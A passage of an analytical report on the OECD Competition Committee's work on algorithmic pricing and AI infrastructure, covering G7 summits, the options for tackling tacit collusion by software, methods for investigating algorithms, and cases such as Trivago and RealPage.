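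Canada also received OECD analysis that drew on its own work. The OECD took a point about predatory pricing from a discussion paper on algorithmic pricing that Canada's Competition Bureau had published in June 2025. A firm that wants to drive out a competitor normally sells at a loss and recovers the money once the competitor has gone. Software could let the firm cut prices only for the customers most likely to leave while charging the others more, so that it recovers its losses straight away.

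The host therefore picked a subject it was already working on, and the OECD supplied a synthesis. This gives the OECD some influence over how the authorities frame a problem, but little over which problems they take up. Because Canada made its request to the OECD as a whole and the Secretariat wrote the paper, a sceptic could fairly attribute this influence more to the OECD's staff than to the committee.

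The G7 authorities also keep a compendium of their approaches to digital markets, which dates from the UK's presidency in 2021. The update they published for the Ottawa summit describes each authority's work and what their approaches have in common. The compendium is the authorities' own publication, so it is not evidence of OECD influence, although it serves much the same purpose as part of the OECD's paper.

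The Autorité de la concurrence listed delegates in Ottawa from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the EU, but none from the US, although both US antitrust agencies belong to the group.

### The 2026 summit on AI inputs

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and turned to generative AI. The Autorité de la concurrence and the French economy ministry's competition directorate hosted the G7 competition summit in Paris on 4 December, according to the Autorité's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, the G7's digital ministers had said the summit would cover inputs such as computing power, data, energy and talent.

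The OECD Competition Committee had held its roundtable on AI infrastructure exactly a year before the summit, and the Secretariat's summary, *Résumé de la table ronde sur la concurrence dans les infrastructures d’intelligence* (2026), is dated July. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief published on 24 June, describes a lively market for models that depends on much more concentrated markets for inputs. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by almost 80%. But Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics chips in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The brief recommends that competition authorities work with energy and digital regulators so that a bottleneck in chips or electricity does not damage competition elsewhere.

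France did commission at least one OECD paper for its presidency, on the open release of AI models. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* describes it as preparation for the digital ministers' meeting. The policy brief, by contrast, is not labelled as a G7 commission. Its subject matches the summit's, but that match calls for the same caution as the resemblance between May's note and the joint statement.

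The French authority raised energy early. The May 2024 note had no heading for energy, but at the June 2024 hearing the French delegate told the committee that AI would use more and more of it. The delegate also warned that AI companies might expand into energy markets, citing a Microsoft partnership on nuclear fusion. By 2026, energy was in the OECD's brief and on the ministers' list for a summit that France was hosting.

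## Whether the work stayed descriptive, and what enforcement followed

Officials can learn a good deal from the OECD's papers on AI about what could go wrong in a market, but perhaps not what to do about it. In 2017 the Secretariat asked whether authorities should revise the legal concept of "agreement" to deal with tacit collusion by software. A 2023 OECD note by Capobianco and Westrik still listed this among the main unresolved issues. Ania Thiemann of the OECD's Competition Division wrote a background note for December 2025 on industries that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets*. She called tacit collusion by generative AI hypothetical so far and left the question of who would be liable for it to future research.

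The chair closed the 2023 roundtable by proposing another, according to the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Algorithmic Competition* (2023). The chair of the December 2025 session on chips and data centres similarly closed it by noting the need for "continued work", according to the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Competition in AI infrastructure* (2026).

No prominent critic seems to have made this case against the committee at length, so the best way to test it is to read the papers. The criticism is largely right about tacit collusion but largely wrong about how to investigate software.

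### Tacit collusion by software

Existing law may not reach programs that learn to collude by themselves. In the OECD's 2023 note, Capobianco and Westrik collected several ways to close this gap, mostly from academics:

- Lawmakers could redefine "agreement" so that it no longer depends on communication or a meeting of minds.
- Firms could be liable for practices that make coordination easier, such as telling competitors what data their software uses. Authorities usually treat these practices only as indirect evidence of an agreement.
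- Authorities could block mergers that make collusion by software more likely and bring no offsetting benefit.
- A regulator could pay one supplier to run a "disruptive" algorithm that charges low prices and upsets the others' coordination.
- A regulator could freeze the price of the cheapest seller for a while. Its rivals could then undercut it and win customers before it had a chance to respond.

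The last three options come from the law professor Michal Gal, who also spoke at the roundtable. Capobianco and Westrik did not rank the options or recommend one. They wrote that authorities should consider such proposals if collusion by software is or becomes more common.

In the discussion, Norway suggested restricting how often firms can change their prices and how much they can collect about competitors' prices. Australia replied that Perth had already restricted how often petrol stations could change prices. Price cycles there became longer, and prices rose above those in regions without the rule. The Secretariat's note does not mention Perth's experience, which is relevant to any authority considering such a rule, although one city's petrol market can't settle whether these rules work.

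The EU told the same roundtable that it had no clear answer yet on how to apply its rules to software that colludes autonomously. It thought the law should forbid algorithms to do anything it forbids people to do, and suggested that firms might be liable for failing to supervise their software. Emilio Calvano, an economist who studies pricing algorithms, found this idea useful but warned that companies struggle to anticipate how their algorithms will affect a market. Gal wanted authorities to look at firms' conduct rather than search for an agreement, and suggested making firms prove that their algorithms do no harm.

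A formal recommendation would have needed much more common ground. The OECD Council adopts recommendations by mutual agreement of the member countries, so one government can block a proposal. The papers authorities submitted in 2023, which the OECD published in summary, show how unsettled their views were. Brazil considered its law "more than sufficient" where an algorithm merely carries messages between firms, but expected intent to be very hard to prove where the firms had no contact. Germany thought it impossible to predict whether the law would have to change. The European Commission described many points as open to debate.

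The Council's 2019 Recommendation on hard-core cartels covers agreements, concerted practices and arrangements between competitors, so it still leaves open what to do about software that needs none of them.

The lack of consensus better explains why there is no recommendation than why the background notes offer only a list, because the Secretariat could have argued for a particular rule in a note without anyone's consent. Its staff still had good reasons for caution, since they write for governments that disagree and the evidence was thin.

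### The objection from business

Business at OECD, by contrast, warned against "overzealous enforcement" in its paper for the 2023 roundtable. It said the number of cases involving collusion by algorithm had "not grown significantly" since 2017.

Business at OECD argued mainly that punishing firms for using pricing algorithms would outlaw conduct that had been legal for generations. Competition law has long allowed a firm to watch its competitors and charge the most profitable price, and in its view an algorithm does the same thing faster and better. It wanted authorities to act only on evidence that competitors had knowingly committed themselves to a joint pricing scheme, and it saw no need for a wider definition of "agreement" or for new investigative powers. It also opposed making firms publish their algorithms, partly because competitors could then design software to anticipate and coordinate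 with them.

This is a serious objection, close to the one Donald Turner made in 1962. The argument from the small number of cases is weaker, because tacit collusion is legal in most jurisdictions and authorities would bring few cases against it however common it was. Business at OECD partly recognised this problem when it asked whether agencies were "missing" anything or whether the harm was taking longer to appear.

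Prices are better evidence than case counts. Capobianco and Westrik reported that margins at German petrol stations rose by 28% where two local competitors had both adopted pricing software. The finding covers only one industry, but a rise that depends on a nearby competitor is what you would expect if the software weakened competition rather than just improving demand forecasts.

The warning about zeal also hardly applied to what the Secretariat had proposed. Capobianco and Westrik had written that investigations should be proportionate to the harm, and Business at OECD quoted the line with approval.

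### How to investigate an algorithm

Capobianco and Westrik gave much more practical help on investigations. They set out these methods, taking most of those in the first five rows from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation:

| Method | What investigators do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User survey | Ask people about their experience of a service | People misremember, and their answers rarely show what caused a problem |
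| Scraping | Use a program to collect prices or search results from a website | A small change to the site can break the program |
| Interface audit | Request data through a channel the company provides for other software | The public channel may not offer the data they need |
| "Sock puppets" | Invent users with different profiles and compare what each one sees | Invented users only approximate real ones |
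| Crowd-sourcing | Have real users record what they see | Has been shown to work only on desktop computers, not phones |
| Code review | Read the program, or a plain description of it | Does not show how the program behaves in its real environment |
| Black-box testing | Compare the program's inputs with its outputs | Shows little about why the program acts as it does |
| White-box testing | Use knowledge of the program's structure to choose test inputs | Explains little about inputs they have not tested |

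Investigators can use the first five methods before they open a formal case, because these methods don't require the company's code or data. The last three generally do, and authorities can get access through raids or compulsory requests. Capobianco and Westrik also advised investigators to find out early what the software is for, who built it and what risks its developers identified. Investigators may find the answer in a company's documents before they have to read any code.

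The main example is the Australian competition authority's case against Trivago, whose advertisements promised the best price for a hotel. The authority's data scientists read the code line by line. At the trial, the two sides' experts used different methods to work out which inputs most influenced the ranking and reached different conclusions, but they agreed that in 66% of listings, the offer Trivago displayed most prominently was not the cheapest. The court eventually fined Trivago 44.7 million Australian dollars. This was a consumer protection case, but it shows that a simple count can matter more than a full explanation of the software.

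Experts at the roundtable disagreed about how far investigators need to look inside an algorithm. Cathy O'Neil, who runs a firm that audits algorithms, recommended working out whom an algorithm might harm and then measuring its results. Calvano preferred to run real algorithms in artificial markets, where investigators control the inputs. O'Neil doubted that the findings would hold in real markets.

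The methods work better on a single company's conduct than on collusion, because prices may rise through the interaction of several programs, none of which contains an instruction to collude. The Secretariat's practical advice is therefore weakest on this kind of collusion, a problem the law has not resolved either.

It is also hard to show that authorities learned these methods from the OECD. Of 35 authorities surveyed, 11 had a data unit by the end of 2019. In 2022, the year before the note came out, 19 of 32 had one. Italy's authority used scraping and sock puppets in a study of air fares to Sicily and Sardinia that began in November 2023. In its 2025 paper for the G7, the OECD described these techniques as in line with the CMA's 2021 study and did not mention its own note.

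### Advice on AI infrastructure

The advice on AI infrastructure is more general. *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (OECD, 2025), Jackson and Hogg's background note for the December 2025 roundtable, calls in its abstract for close monitoring and "a balanced mix of enforcement and advocacy tools". In the June 2026 policy brief, the OECD asks for "sustained vigilance". Few authorities would object to either recommendation. The Secretariat was a little more specific at the roundtable, suggesting that guidance or warning letters could influence companies without a long enforcement case.

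Delegates' contributions were more useful to officials reviewing mergers. Korea explained why it had made Synopsys sell parts of the combined business before it could buy Ansys, another maker of chip-design software. Together the companies would have had more than half of each of three markets, and customers were reluctant to switch. Korea also considered whether the merged company could shut out rivals by bundling its products, but dismissed the concern, partly because customers usually pick the best tool for each task.

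The European Commission described its decision to clear, without conditions, Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among AI chips. The Commission had examined whether Nvidia could stop rivals' software from working with its chips. It found that the necessary tools were openly available and that Nvidia could not see which rivals used which tools. Nvidia also had little to gain from blocking them, since the market for such software was tiny compared with its chip business.

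An authority can apply the same tests to the mergers it reviews. This makes the committee more useful than a reader would expect from its background notes, although the summary of the discussion came out more than five months after the meeting.

Business at OECD also attended this session. It called the background note balanced but again warned against acting too early, this time because pre-emptive enforcement might discourage investment in AI infrastructure.

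### Cases and laws on pricing software

By July 2025 there was still little enforcement that could be credited to the OECD or anyone else. In its G7 paper, the OECD found "only a limited number of cases" on algorithmic pricing, mostly about familiar offences such as price-fixing and exchanging information. Most authorities had responded mainly with studies and consultations. The OECD thought it too early to say whether much more enforcement would follow.

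Some of the best-known cases are ordinary cartels that happened to use software. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, found that two suppliers had agreed not to pursue each other's customers and had used a common algorithm to ensure that they didn't. The American and British cases against sellers of posters on Amazon date from 2015 and 2016, before the committee's first roundtable on algorithms.

Spain's case against estate agents is closer to what the Secretariat feared, because the agents coordinated through shared software. Spain described the case to the committee in 2023. The agents listed properties in a common database, which also fixed minimum commissions for the agent who found the property and the agent who found the buyer or tenant. The competition authority treated the arrangement as a cartel and penalised two estate-agency franchisors and several technology companies that had helped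 them. Its intelligence unit had started the case in 2019 from press reports and the agents' websites, and investigators then raided several premises. Nothing in Spain's account suggests that the committee prompted the case.

In France, a 2018 complaint alleged that carmakers had used another company's pricing software to coordinate the prices of spare parts. The accused in this case, by contrast, were cleared in November 2022, so sharing software is evidently not enough to prove collusion.

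The largest test has come in the United States, where the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords. They accused the company of helping landlords exchange sensitive information and align their rents, and of monopolising the market for such software. In January 2025 they added several landlords to the case, and the department proposed a settlement with one of them, Cortland. The settlement would bar Cortland from using competitors' sensitive data to train or run a pricing model, and would allow it to use another company's pricing software only under a court-appointed monitor. In November 2025 the department also proposed a settlement with RealPage that would stop its software from using competitors' current private data to set rents.

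New York and California also passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. New York prohibited landlords from coordinating rents through shared algorithms. California's law covers all industries and forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends.

The lawsuit and the laws all concern the danger that Capobianco and Westrik had put first in 2023, when they advised authorities to look for markets in which several firms use the same supplier's pricing software. The order of events suggests that the OECD's work did not prompt these actions. Tenants had already sued RealPage by then, and Capobianco and Westrik cited those lawsuits as one of their reasons for ranking shared software so high. When the OECD described the Justice Department's case in a 2025 paper to the G7, it did not claim to have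 contributed to the case, although elsewhere in the paper it wrote of its "key role" in supporting its members. Some brief or legislative report may still cite the OECD.

The European Commission has gone further than the committee in telling companies where the legal limits are. Business at OECD described an example from the Commission's 2022 draft guidelines, which were public before the 2023 roundtable. The Commission considered competitors likely to break EU law if they used a shared tool with a rule such as "charge 5% less than this rival", even if they had never explicitly agreed to align their prices.
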